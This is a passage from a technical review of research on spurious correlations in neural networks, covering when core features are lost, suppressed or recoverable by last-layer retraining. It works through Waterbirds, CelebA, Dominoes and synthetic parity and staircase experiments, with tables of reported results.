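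When Du tested the network on all combinations of digit and picture, the network behaved like a decision tree. It used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels, then used the picture to choose between them. When dogs appeared with the digit that had been paired with automobiles and cats in training, the network classified 99% of them as cats.

| Network | Exact label | Vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
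| Trained with digits | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| The same, after last-layer retraining | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on the pictures alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

The retrained network's ability to tell apart labels within a broad category, which the digit made redundant, was badly degraded, but its ability to tell apart the broad categories, which training still required, was nearly intact. Among pictures that it put in the right broad category, it chose the right label about 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the network trained on pictures alone and 50% for guessing. Both distinctions concern the same pictures in the same network, so the overall correlation is too coarse to predict what happens to a core feature. The effect on each part of the core feature depends on whether the spurious feature can replace that part.

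### Did the network learn the feature or inherit it?

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks extract core features well even without minority groups. Judging that conclusion requires a baseline, which they provide for the two image datasets by refitting the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on either dataset. They also trained networks from random weights. The refits behind the decoded figures below use validation data, except in the last row.

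| Starting weights | Training on the dataset | Waterbirds, decoded | CelebA, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Random | Full training set | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet | Full training set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet | Minority groups deleted | 89.9% | 89.0% |

On Waterbirds, the ImageNet network without fine-tuning is within 1.2 points of the one fine-tuned without minorities. The smaller refit set may hide some benefit of fine-tuning, but a gap this small is little evidence of new learning. In another control that suggests the same, Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the training set and fine-tuned the whole ImageNet network on the balanced validation images, and it scored 89.3%. A decoded accuracy of 90% at ρ = 100% is therefore mainly evidence that fine-tuning preserved a feature learned in pretraining.

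Core features learned in pretraining may not even survive further training. *Freeze then Train* (2022) compares how accurately the core feature can be decoded before and after standard training, and argues that the effect depends on noise, meaning the part of the label that a feature cannot explain. Training improves decoding when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one and worsens it when the core feature is noisier. At ρ = 95%, the background fails to explain 5% of Waterbirds labels, and fine-tuning raises decoded accuracy from 88.7% to 92.9%. At ρ = 100%, the background explains every training label, but the birds explain slightly fewer because some labels are wrong. Fine-tuning should then reduce decoded accuracy, but it was 89.9% after fine-tuning, with no sign of harm. Fine-tuning may have been too brief or too gentle to erase the features learned from ImageNet.

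Larger pretrained networks make Waterbirds even less informative. Izmailov and colleagues tested ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. It reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They concluded that nobody should use Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

When trained from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, the network scores low and appears not to learn birds. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 4,795 images, but size can't be the whole explanation. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained an 18-layer ResNet from random weights on a similar number of bird images with randomly assigned backgrounds, and it misclassified only 7.1% of test images. When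 they made the background predictive in 15 of every 16 images, the error rose to 26.9%. These figures are averages over all test images, and the training recipe differs, so they don't give a ceiling on worst-group accuracy. But they suggest that a few thousand images can teach a network to recognise these birds if the background doesn't offer an easier solution.

CelebA gives much better evidence of learning. The network fine-tuned without blond men beats the ImageNet floor by 16 points, though part of that gap could come from its larger refit set. A stricter comparison is with an ImageNet network fine-tuned in full on only the balanced validation data, which reached 84.4%, 4.6 points below the network fine-tuned without blond men. The network trained from random weights reached 85.0%, so a network can learn hair colour from CelebA without ImageNet pretraining, although this one did see blond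 men. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test a network trained from random weights with the minority examples removed, which would have been the cleanest test.

CelebA's floor also depends on the pretrained network. Izmailov and colleagues obtained 88.3% from a ConvNeXt XLarge that had never been trained on CelebA, as much as the ResNet-50 reaches after fine-tuning. In many of their networks, training on CelebA made gender harder to decode, even though gender is correlated with the label. This is consistent with the networks relying mostly on hair colour to predict the label.

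The CelebA result therefore supports only the claim that a network can learn hair colour from women and apply it to blond men it has never seen, once its last layer has been refitted on examples of them. It doesn't show that a network can learn core features under a perfect correlation. CivilComments does have a perfect correlation, but Kirichenko and colleagues give no score there for BERT without fine-tuning. The 66.5% on CivilComments could therefore reflect features learned during fine-tuning, features that survived from pretraining, or both.

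### Where in the network the core feature is lost

All of these decoded accuracies come from the last hidden layer. A feature could fade there and still be available in earlier layers. To find where the feature is lost, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks on clean data, where the spurious feature is useless, and on skewed data, where it predicts the label most of the time. They then built hybrids of the two kinds of network.

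1. Divide the network into six blocks. The last one is the final linear layer.
2. Train one copy on skewed data. In parallel, train a second copy that shares its lower blocks but updates its upper blocks on clean versions of the same images.
3. Measure how much worse this hybrid does on clean test images than a network trained entirely on clean data. They call this difference "core feature forgetting" by the lower blocks.
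4. Move the boundary up one block at a time and record how much each block adds.

The total damage splits into two parts:

error(skewed) − error(clean) = [error(skewed) − error(hybrid)] + [error(hybrid) − error(clean)]

The first part disappears when the upper blocks train on clean data. The second remains because the lower blocks have lost something.

The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) with a handwritten digit blended into one corner. The spurious feature was forced to match the label in either 15/16 or 127/128 of the images. It could still match by chance in the rest, so m was about 5.6% or 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and about 3.1% or 0.4% on the two-class datasets.

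They report that core features are forgotten mostly in the deeper layers. In the fine-tuned networks with the stronger skew, the final linear layer accounts for 67% to 88% of the forgetting, the block before it for 11% to 30%, and all earlier blocks together for less than 10%. Because the final linear layer only weights the features it receives, retraining it can restore what it "forgets". Most of the forgetting is therefore the "present but unused" state, and only the remaining 12% to 33% is degradation of the representation.

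Multiplying these shares by the errors that Tsoy and Konstantinov report gives the size of each part in percentage points. The rows below are for CIFAR-10 with a strongly visible digit:

| Network | m | Error added by the skew | Removed by retraining the last layer | Left in the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, pretrained | 5.6% | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Small vision transformer, pretrained | 0.7% | 14.1 | 11.4 | 2.7 |
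| ResNet-18, random weights | 5.6% | 18.6 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-18, random weights | 0.7% | 41.4 | 30.6 | 10.8 |

Cutting the minority share eightfold multiplies the recoverable error by 3.4 in the pretrained network and by 2.5 in the other. The error left in the representation grows much less, by factors of 1.4 and 1.7. The order of events was the same with the coloured digits. However, two values of m are too few to reveal a threshold. This "retraining" also has an advantage over the usual kind because it trains the last layer on the whole clean dataset.

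Pretraining also affects how much of the forgetting occurs in the lower layers. In the ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds from random weights, at m of about 0.4%, the blocks below the last two account for 23% of the forgetting, or about 7 points of error. In the fine-tuned version, they account for 5%, or less than one point. Lower layers that already work well seem to change little when trained on a skewed task, but those that have to learn from skewed data never fully acquire the core feature.

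The loss comes from blocks adapting to one another, so these percentages don't measure how much each block contributes on its own. When Tsoy and Konstantinov kept a single block from the skewed network and trained all the others on clean data, the others usually compensated and the error hardly rose.

### What this means for a verdict of "absent"

If the damage is concentrated near the output, a classifier that can read earlier layers should do better. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. They pooled the features from all layers, used a penalty to select the most useful ones on balanced data, and refitted a linear classifier on those. The figures are worst-group accuracies over five runs:

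| Dataset | Last layer only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7% | 88.6 ± 0.5% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.8% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.9 ± 0.5% |

Only the CelebA gain is clearly larger than the spread between runs, and results on Waterbirds get worse. Most of the selected features came from late layers. So in fine-tuned networks trained with some minority examples, the last hidden layer lacks at most a little of the core feature.

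*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports a larger effect across a range of distribution shifts. Classifiers fitted to intermediate layers often generalised substantially better than those fitted to the last hidden layer. In many cases, an intermediate-layer classifier fitted only on the original distribution performed nearly as well as a last-layer classifier refitted on examples from the new one.

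The finding that the core feature is absent for cars and trucks at ρ = 100% therefore applies to the last hidden layer. Du suspected that intermediate layers also lose the information when the correlation is perfect, but didn't probe them. Tsoy and Konstantinov examined networks layer by layer, but always left some counterexamples in the data. It is still unknown whether earlier layers retain the core feature at m = 0.

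Finding the core feature in an early layer wouldn't be conclusive on its own, because the input pixels contain the whole vehicle and a powerful enough classifier can recover it from any layer that doesn't destroy information. The same problem affects the hybrids, since a lower boundary leaves more of the network free to relearn the core feature from clean data. Each early layer therefore needs its own floor, measured at that layer before training.

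Recovering a feature from earlier layers can also require more balanced data than is available. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained progressively more of a fine-tuned network from scratch on the balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained either the last layer or the last two, 90.7% for the last block and 35.6% for the whole network. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 88.3%, 87.2%, 83.0% and 77.8%.

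## Synthetic features that differ in difficulty and reliability

With photographs, experimenters cannot control how difficult each feature is or how much of it a pretrained network already represents. Hermann and Lampinen controlled both by creating their own inputs and training networks from random weights.

### Shape, colour and texture

Each of their images shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours, rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random in the frame. They rendered 100,000 images and drew 4,900 for each training set, using seven values of each feature. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, for up to 90 epochs, then froze each network and fitted linear decoders on images where the three features were independent. Before training, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

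When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape was much less so. In two layers of AlexNet and the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, shape was less decodable than in the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the label, texture was less decodable than shape, and in one layer of AlexNet it was also less decodable than before training. Training had therefore removed some of the information about the harder feature from these layers, and by the definitions used here, that feature was absent from them.

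In a second experiment, one feature always determined the label, so the network never needed the other, which matched the label in 10% to 90% of images (10% means no correlation). Hermann and Lampinen mainly tracked what happened to this unneeded feature as it became more reliable, whereas the usual sweep of ρ is used to study the core feature.

Training generally left the correlated feature unchanged or suppressed it, and the amount of suppression stayed roughly constant until the correlation was very high. At a 90% match rate, the feature became slightly more decodable than before training. Raising the match rate from 10% to 80% had little effect, even though it cut the share of mismatched images by a factor of 4.5. The change appeared between 80% and 90%, where that share only halved. This looks like a threshold, but the change is small.

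The target, which is the core feature, was always more decodable than in an untrained network, even when the other feature matched it in 90% of images, leaving about 490 exceptions in a training set. With no exceptions, the harder feature of the pair could fall below the untrained level. Together, the two experiments show that the change from above to below that level happens somewhere between about 490 exceptions and none. The Dominoes experiments have the same kind of gap between ρ = 99% and 100%.

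### A hard feature and an easy one in binary vectors

Their third experiment used strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature, the XOR of two digits, which is true when the two differ. Neither digit alone gives any information about the XOR, so a network has to combine them.

For each example, Hermann and Lampinen chose a label and then drew each half of the string so that its feature matched the label with a set probability. They fixed this probability, the feature's *predictivity*, at 90% for the hard feature and varied it from 50% to 100% for the easy one. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, with five runs per setting.

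The two features make mistakes independently, so it is easy to work out how many training examples favour each:

| Predictivity of the easy feature | Only the hard feature is right | Only the easy feature is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 115 | 13 |
| 65% | 81 | 17 |
| 80% | 46 | 20 |
| 90% | 23 | 23 |
| 100% | 0 | 26 |

Until the easy feature is 90% reliable, following the hard feature alone gives the highest possible accuracy on new data. But the network already relied more on the easy feature when it was 80% reliable, even though examples favouring the hard feature outnumbered those favouring the easy one by more than two to one.

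The hard feature also disappeared from the representation. A linear decoder on the last hidden layer could recover it reliably only when the network was using it, whereas the easy feature was fairly decodable even when it predicted nothing. Hermann and Lampinen also tried decoders with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, but these did little better.

Individual input digits could still be decoded from the last hidden layer with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature built from their half of the string was useless. The layer therefore kept much of the information needed to compute the XOR, but not the XOR itself. If both of the XOR's digits were decoded with 80% accuracy and independent errors, combining them would give the right XOR only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

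When the easy feature is highly predictive, the hard one is absent or nearly absent from the model's representation, so refitting the last layer would recover little. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a neglected core feature is usually present but unused.

### Possible reasons for the missing feature

The training set of 256 examples was too small for the network to learn the hard feature fully. Even when the easy feature was only 65% reliable, far less than the hard one, the network used the hard feature correctly less than 80% of the time. The larger set of 2,048 examples didn't help, because it was used only for the decoders.

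Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that similar networks can learn an even harder feature, the parity of four digits (whether their sum is odd). They used larger training sets and gave the easy and hard features separate outputs, and the network computed both perfectly on new data. The failure with 256 examples is therefore not due to a limit of the architecture. But the hard feature had more data and also no longer competed to predict the same label, so their design can't separate the effects of these two changes.

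Even in those successful networks, the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer than the hard one did. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed only the easy feature, although the network computed both perfectly. Such a plot can therefore miss a fully learned feature, a problem the decoders in the 2020 experiment avoid by testing for the hard feature directly.

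Another possible reason is that the core feature predicted the wrong label for 10% of examples, about 26 of the 256. To fit those examples, the network had to memorise them or use the easy feature. When the easy feature is perfect, it predicts every label and the core feature adds nothing, so it is unsurprising that the network loses the core feature. This can't explain the early switch at 80%, where the core feature was still the better predictor.

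Suppression does not require a small dataset or an imperfect core feature. In the XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the core feature has no errors and every training step uses fresh examples, yet the core feature is still suppressed as the minority share goes to zero.

The lack of pretraining probably explains much of the contrast with Waterbirds, where an ImageNet network could already distinguish the birds before fine-tuning. Here the untrained network gave about 75% accuracy on the easy feature and chance accuracy on the hard XOR feature, so it started training without the XOR feature.

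Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of learning order by training a network on the hard feature until it converged and only then adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap in how much variation each feature explained, but the easy feature still dominated. Because their networks always had to output both features, it is unknown whether a network would retain a pretrained XOR feature when trained on labels that the easy feature alone predicts.

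### Core noise against spurious noise

In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang use a simple model to derive their condition that the core feature must be less noisy than the spurious one. The input has a core part x₁ and a spurious part x₂:

y = x₁β + core noise

x₂ = yγ + spurious noise (in training)

x₂ = spurious noise (at test)

Here β and γ are fixed directions. The network has two linear layers, so its output is xWb, where W produces the representation and b is the last layer. Ye and colleagues train both layers on unlimited data, then freeze W and refit b under test conditions.

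Let C and S be the variances of the core and spurious noise. The lowest training loss comes from combining the two features, with the core feature receiving a share

α = S/(C + S)

of the weight. If the spurious feature is noisy, α is close to 1 and the network relies mostly on the core feature. If the spurious feature is very reliable, α is small. Refitting the last layer then has to scale the weak core signal up, but the representation mixes the two features, so this also amplifies the now useless spurious part.

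They prove that when C < S, the test error after retraining, given enough training, is at most (1 + C/S) times the minimum possible error. When C > S, they prove that it is at least (1 + κC/(2S)) times the minimum, where κ is at most 1 and depends on the data and the learned weights. Retraining can therefore leave a large error when C is much larger than S.

The theory divides problems at C = S, but it predicts that α changes gradually across that line, even when S is plotted on a logarithmic axis. With C fixed, lowering S a hundredfold, from 10C to C/10, reduces α from 91% to 9%, with 50% at C = S.

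For classification, Ye and colleagues measure noise as a share of labels, so spurious noise is the minority share m. Core noise does not change with ρ. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a dataset would cross the line at about ρ = 98%, though the exact position is uncertain because a share of wrong labels is not a variance. If all the labels were correct, the line would lie at ρ = 100%, where both noises are zero and α is undefined. The theory therefore doesn't determine what should happen when the labels are clean and the correlation is perfect, as in Dominoes.

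The condition also doesn't account for how difficult each feature is to learn. In the binary experiment with an 80% easy feature, the network lost the core feature even though core noise was 10% and spurious noise was 20%, which should favour the core feature. The theorem doesn't cover this case because a linear network can't compute an XOR.

Ye and colleagues used the Dominoes images of cars and trucks and flipped labels to set core noise and spurious noise each to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, giving 25 combinations. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights and compared its decoded accuracy before and after. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when core noise was below spurious noise. As core noise rose or spurious noise fell, this gain shrank and became a loss of up to 12 points. Lowering spurious noise from 20% to zero at fixed core noise, which raises ρ from 80% to 100%,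 consistently reduced the gain or increased the loss.

On Waterbirds, they kept spurious noise at 5% and raised core noise. On CelebA, they first removed most non-blond women, which lowered spurious noise from 42% to 6%. The table gives decoded accuracy in the worse of two groups. These groups are defined by the spurious feature alone, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier four-group results.

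| Core noise | Waterbirds, ImageNet features | Waterbirds, after training | CelebA, ImageNet features | CelebA, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| 8% | 92.7% | 88.5% | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 92.4% |

On Waterbirds, training becomes harmful between 4% and 6% core noise, as the theory predicts, but accuracy doesn't drop suddenly there. On CelebA, the effect of core noise is in the predicted direction, but training still helps slightly at 10%, well past the 6% at which the theory predicts it becomes harmful.

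The labels used for refitting were noisy too, but this can't explain the drop on Waterbirds, because refitting the ImageNet features on the same labels hardly reduced accuracy. When Ye and colleagues froze some of the ImageNet features before training the rest, accuracy at 10% core noise was 92.4% instead of 87.6%. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had overwritten useful features.

### Predictivity and availability

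A theory that covers the XOR result needs a measure of a feature's difficulty as well as its reliability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They describe difficulty in terms of *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input.

They generated two numbers for each example, one core and one spurious, so that the sign of each predicted the label at a chosen rate. They set this rate at 90% for the core feature and varied it between 50% and 90% for the spurious one. To build the input, they multiplied each number by a scale factor and a random direction in 100 dimensions, then added the results. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available. In another version, they made the core feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

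To measure reliance, they classified a grid of 900 test points and checked whether the predictions matched the sign of the spurious or the core feature. Some reliance on the spurious feature was statistically justified because the two features were correlated even within a class, so they subtracted the best possible classifier's reliance and called the remainder *shortcut bias*.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger with nonlinear units than with linear ones. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images of a coloured circle and square, where the spurious object was more available because it covered more pixels. When the spurious object had four times the area of the core object,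 it biased a ResNet-18 even when it was less predictive.

They also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer, using approximations that include tightly clustered data. A linear network had no availability bias. For a network with standard nonlinear units (ReLU), the two features have equal influence when

aₛμₛ = a꜀μ꜀

where a is a feature's scale and μ its average distance from the decision boundary, which increases with predictivity. At 90% predictivity μ is 1.28, and at 80% it is 0.84. By this formula, a spurious feature with 80% predictivity needs only about 1.5 times the scale to match a core feature with 90%. The difference in influence first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the bias near that point may be very weak.

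*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar trade-off for the speed of learning. Early in training, a network learns the spurious feature faster if

βₛ(2ρ − 1) > β꜀

where β is the strength of each feature. If the spurious feature is twice as strong, this happens above ρ = 75%, and if it is ten times as strong, above 55%. The condition concerns which feature grows faster at first, so it can't determine whether the core feature catches up later.

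The assumption of tightly clustered data matters for linear networks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, allowed examples to vary within each cluster. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, a cluster that contains a share π of the data influences the output with a weight of

w = πd/(σ² + πd²)

where d is the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² is the average variance within clusters. When σ² is zero, the weight doesn't depend on π, so a rare group has as much influence as a common one. Otherwise, the weight falls as the group becomes rarer and reaches half its maximum at π = σ²/d². If σ² is 1% of d², that point is at 1% of the data. As with α above, the decline is gradual.

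Lim and colleagues also measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18, defining it as how closely a set of labels aligns with the patterns the network can learn fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, "shortcut labels" were more available than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this result is less independent than it looks.

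Hermann and colleagues also varied both properties on Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on datasets in which the bird was 99% predictive. As they made the background more predictive from one training set to the next, accuracy on mismatched images fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. At a given background predictivity, they could raise this accuracy by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or adding noise to it. The ρ at which a network stops using the core feature therefore also depends on how available the spurious feature is.

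All of these reliance scores are calculated from the network's answers, so they measure how much the network uses the features and don't show whether it still represents the core feature. The cause can be identified in one condition, where Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer. Background predictivity still affected accuracy on mismatched birds. Because the frozen layers were identical at every setting, the entire effect came from how the last layer weighted the features.

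## Boolean tasks that separate training time from data size

Hermann and Lampinen trained their network on only 256 examples, so it could have lost the hard feature because it had too few examples or because the easy feature slowed its learning. Qiu and colleagues built a similar task with computer-generated inputs, which let them give the network new examples at every step or reuse a fixed set.

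### Parities and staircases

Each input is a string of bits with the value +1 or −1, and each feature is a function of some of those bits. A *parity* is the product of its bits. With two bits, it is an XOR like the one in the previous experiment. A *staircase* adds up the first bit, the product of the first two, the product of the first three, and so on. Its value is +1 if the sum is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The number of bits a function uses is its *degree*. Here are four of the eight possible inputs at degree 3:

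| Bits | Parity | Staircase sum | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 |

If even one bit of a parity is unknown, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Finding only some of the bits therefore doesn't help a network predict the product, and training time grows exponentially with the degree. A staircase is easier to learn. In the three-bit case, the first bit alone gives the right answer for six of the eight inputs. A network can learn that bit first and then add the others one at a time, so training time grows only polynomially with the degree. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider staircases more like real data.

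The label always equals the core feature. The spurious feature is computed from different bits, and the remaining bits are noise. With probability ρ, the generator draws random strings until it gets one in which the two features agree. Otherwise it draws until they disagree. If each feature is +1 half the time, this changes only how often the features agree, and each feature's bits, taken alone, stay uniformly random. A dataset with ρ = 90% is then equivalent to a mixture in which the features are made to agree in 80% of examples and are independent in the other 20%.

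The degree of each feature sets its difficulty independently of ρ. Many experiments pair a spurious parity of degree 4 with a core parity of degree 10, or a spurious staircase of degree 7 with a core staircase of degree 14.

Qiu and colleagues measure two correlations on data where the core and spurious features are unrelated. The core correlation is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and the *spurious correlation* is the same measure with answers compared to the spurious feature instead. A network that follows only the spurious feature scores about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. For the decoded version of each correlation, they refit the last layer to the corresponding feature on up to 2,000 balanced examples and test it on up to 2,000 more.

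### Training on unlimited fresh data

In the first set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on new random examples in every batch. They counted how many epochs, here blocks of 10,000 examples, the network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95.

In these runs, training time rose steeply above a reported threshold of about ρ = 80%. For parities, it was much longer above 90%. Yet even at ρ = 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature completely. It also used the feature, since learning was measured from the network's own predictions and not from a refitted layer. In contrast, the digit networks had worst-group accuracies near zero at similar correlations.

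Qiu and colleagues publish the training times only as curves, so it is hard to check the bend at 80% against equal ratios of m. Their smooth slow-down factor implies that training takes about nine times as long at 99% as at 90%, so a threshold may not be needed to explain the very slow parity runs. Any threshold in these experiments would be in training time, not in what the network finally learns.

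Simpler spurious features delayed the core feature more. But a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one still caused a substantial delay.

With parity functions, the network first follows the spurious feature almost perfectly and learns the core feature later. With staircase functions, it learns parts of both at the same time.

### Training on a fixed dataset

With fresh data, the network can make up for a low minority share by training longer, because it keeps seeing new counterexamples. At ρ = 99%, every 10,000 fresh examples include about 100 counterexamples. A fixed set of 40,000 examples contains about 400, however long the network trains.

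Qiu and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of 20,000 to 60,000 examples. The settings that had only slowed learning on fresh data now gave a worse final result. They conclude that a spurious correlation increases the number of examples needed to learn the core feature. Memorisation is a likely reason, because once a network has fitted its few counterexamples individually, they no longer move it towards the general rule. Training on fresh data never repeats a batch, so memorising doesn't help.

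On fixed sets of parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. The parity runs differed most when ρ was high and the spurious parity was complex, while the staircase runs were consistent. Averaging over parity runs could hide a threshold, because the average could decline gradually even if each run either learned the core feature or failed.

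At a ρ of 99%, a model therefore learns the core feature fully when trained on fresh data, but the feature can remain degraded when the dataset is fixed. The final state depends on the number of examples and the length of training as well as on ρ.

### Two tasks where retraining falls short

Last-layer retraining restored most of the core feature in many of these experiments. Qiu and colleagues also designed two tasks in which it did not, by making the spurious feature harder:

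- The "hard staircase" has a spurious staircase of degree 10 and a core staircase of degree 14, with ρ = 90% and 60,000 training examples.
- The "hard Domino" images show a car or a truck as the spurious feature and a cat or a dog as the core feature, with ρ = 95%. All four classes come from CIFAR-10.

The table gives core correlations. The "no correlation" column is for a network trained from scratch at ρ = 50%, and the next column is for the network trained on the skewed data, before any correction.

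| Task | No correlation | Skewed data | Skewed data, then balanced retraining of the last layer | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard staircase | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Hard Domino | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 54% |

The staircase network's accuracy falls from 88% to 78%, and retraining brings it back to 81%. The Domino network's accuracy falls from 85% to 69% and recovers to about 78%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the small set used for retraining, since the networks in the "no correlation" column fitted their last layer on the full training set. But most of the drop in accuracy for the staircase network, and nearly half for the Domino network, apparently comes from the representation.

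The core feature is degraded but still present in the staircase network. A network that always answered +1 would have a core correlation of about 0.21, because at degree 14 the sum can be exactly zero, which counts as +1. The retrained network's correlation is far higher. For the images, there is no score from an untrained network to compare against, so it is less certain that the core feature is degraded rather than absent.

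A common way of correcting the problem without group labels also fails on these tasks. It trains a first network briefly, assumes that the examples it gets wrong are the minority, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. One such method reached a core correlation of 0.28 on the staircase and 0.15 on the images, much worse than with no correction. When a network learns both features at once, its early mistakes don't identify the minority examples. On both tasks, the number of examples in both the inferred and true minority groups, divided by the number in at least one of them, stayed below 0.5.

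### Separate neurons for the two features

In the Boolean tasks, the weights show directly which bits each hidden neuron responds to. Qiu and colleagues found that the neurons split into two largely separate subnetworks. Some neurons develop large weights on the spurious bits early in training and keep them. The neurons that later learn the core feature did not have this early spike. A four-layer network trained on staircases showed the same split, with core neurons in one layer taking input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

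LaBonte and Muthukumar saw a similar split in simulations of their XOR task. When m was large enough for the network to learn the XOR, the neurons with large XOR weights were the ones with small spurious weights. A larger minority share produced more of these neurons.

The split helps explain why last-layer retraining works when it does. Qiu and colleagues compared the average last-layer weights of the two groups of neurons before and after retraining:

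| Last layer | Parity, core neurons | Parity, spurious neurons | Staircase, core neurons | Staircase, spurious neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After standard training | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Balanced retraining nearly switches off the spurious neurons. It can't improve what the core neurons compute, so it helps little when those neurons have learned only part of the core feature, as probably happened on the hard staircase.

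Learning the core feature doesn't always erase the spurious one. At high ρ, the spurious feature stayed easy to decode even after long training, with or without a penalty on large weights. At about ρ = 60%, it faded as the network learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the neurons that keep encoding the spurious feature take up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature. This would be a separate reason for the core feature to be missing, and more data wouldn't fix it.

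They also claim a split in image networks, but the evidence there is much weaker. They refitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, then counted the neurons with large weights in each refit. Few neurons appeared in both counts. But the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, and two random selections of the same sizes would overlap just as little:

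| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | In both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

Removing the shared neurons lowered the decoded core correlation by at most 0.06 on all three datasets, so the network doesn't depend on those neurons to represent the core feature. However, these counts don't show that training separated the two features.

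### Pretrained networks

Qiu and colleagues also varied ρ on Domino images, using both random and pretrained starting weights. Changing ρ barely affected the pretrained network, and its spurious correlation stayed low throughout training. As on Waterbirds, the core feature was often highly decodable from the start. The slow-down mainly affects networks that still have to learn the core feature. Even for those networks, the images are a less clean test than the Boolean tasks, because the core correlation stayed well below 0.9.

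### Would the 80% figure hold for other features?

One of the two reasons Qiu and colleagues suggest for a threshold is that a strong correlation makes it harder for a model to learn the core feature, or to unlearn the spurious one, during training. The slow-down factor describes part of this effect, but it changes smoothly with ρ rather than jumping at a threshold.

Their other reason does predict a specific crossing point, because early in training the spurious feature has the stronger influence on the weights only if ρ is high enough. For parities, they derive how much more strongly the first gradient step pushes on a feature's bits than on the noise bits. By their formula, the push is greater for the spurious feature if

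(2ρ − 1) · G(s) > G(c)

where s and c are the degrees of the spurious and core features. G is a quantity that shrinks as the degree rises and also depends on the total number of bits. For 21 bits and a core parity of degree 10, the formula puts the crossing point at these values:

| Degree of the spurious parity | ρ at which its initial push overtakes that of the core parity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52% |
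| 6 | 62% |
| 8 | 82% |

A crossing point near 80% therefore requires two features of similar difficulty. For the pair of degrees 4 and 10, the spurious feature has the advantage at almost any correlation above zero. The condition in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* has the same form. Under that condition, a crossing point of 80% would mean the spurious feature is only about 1.7 times as strong as the core one.

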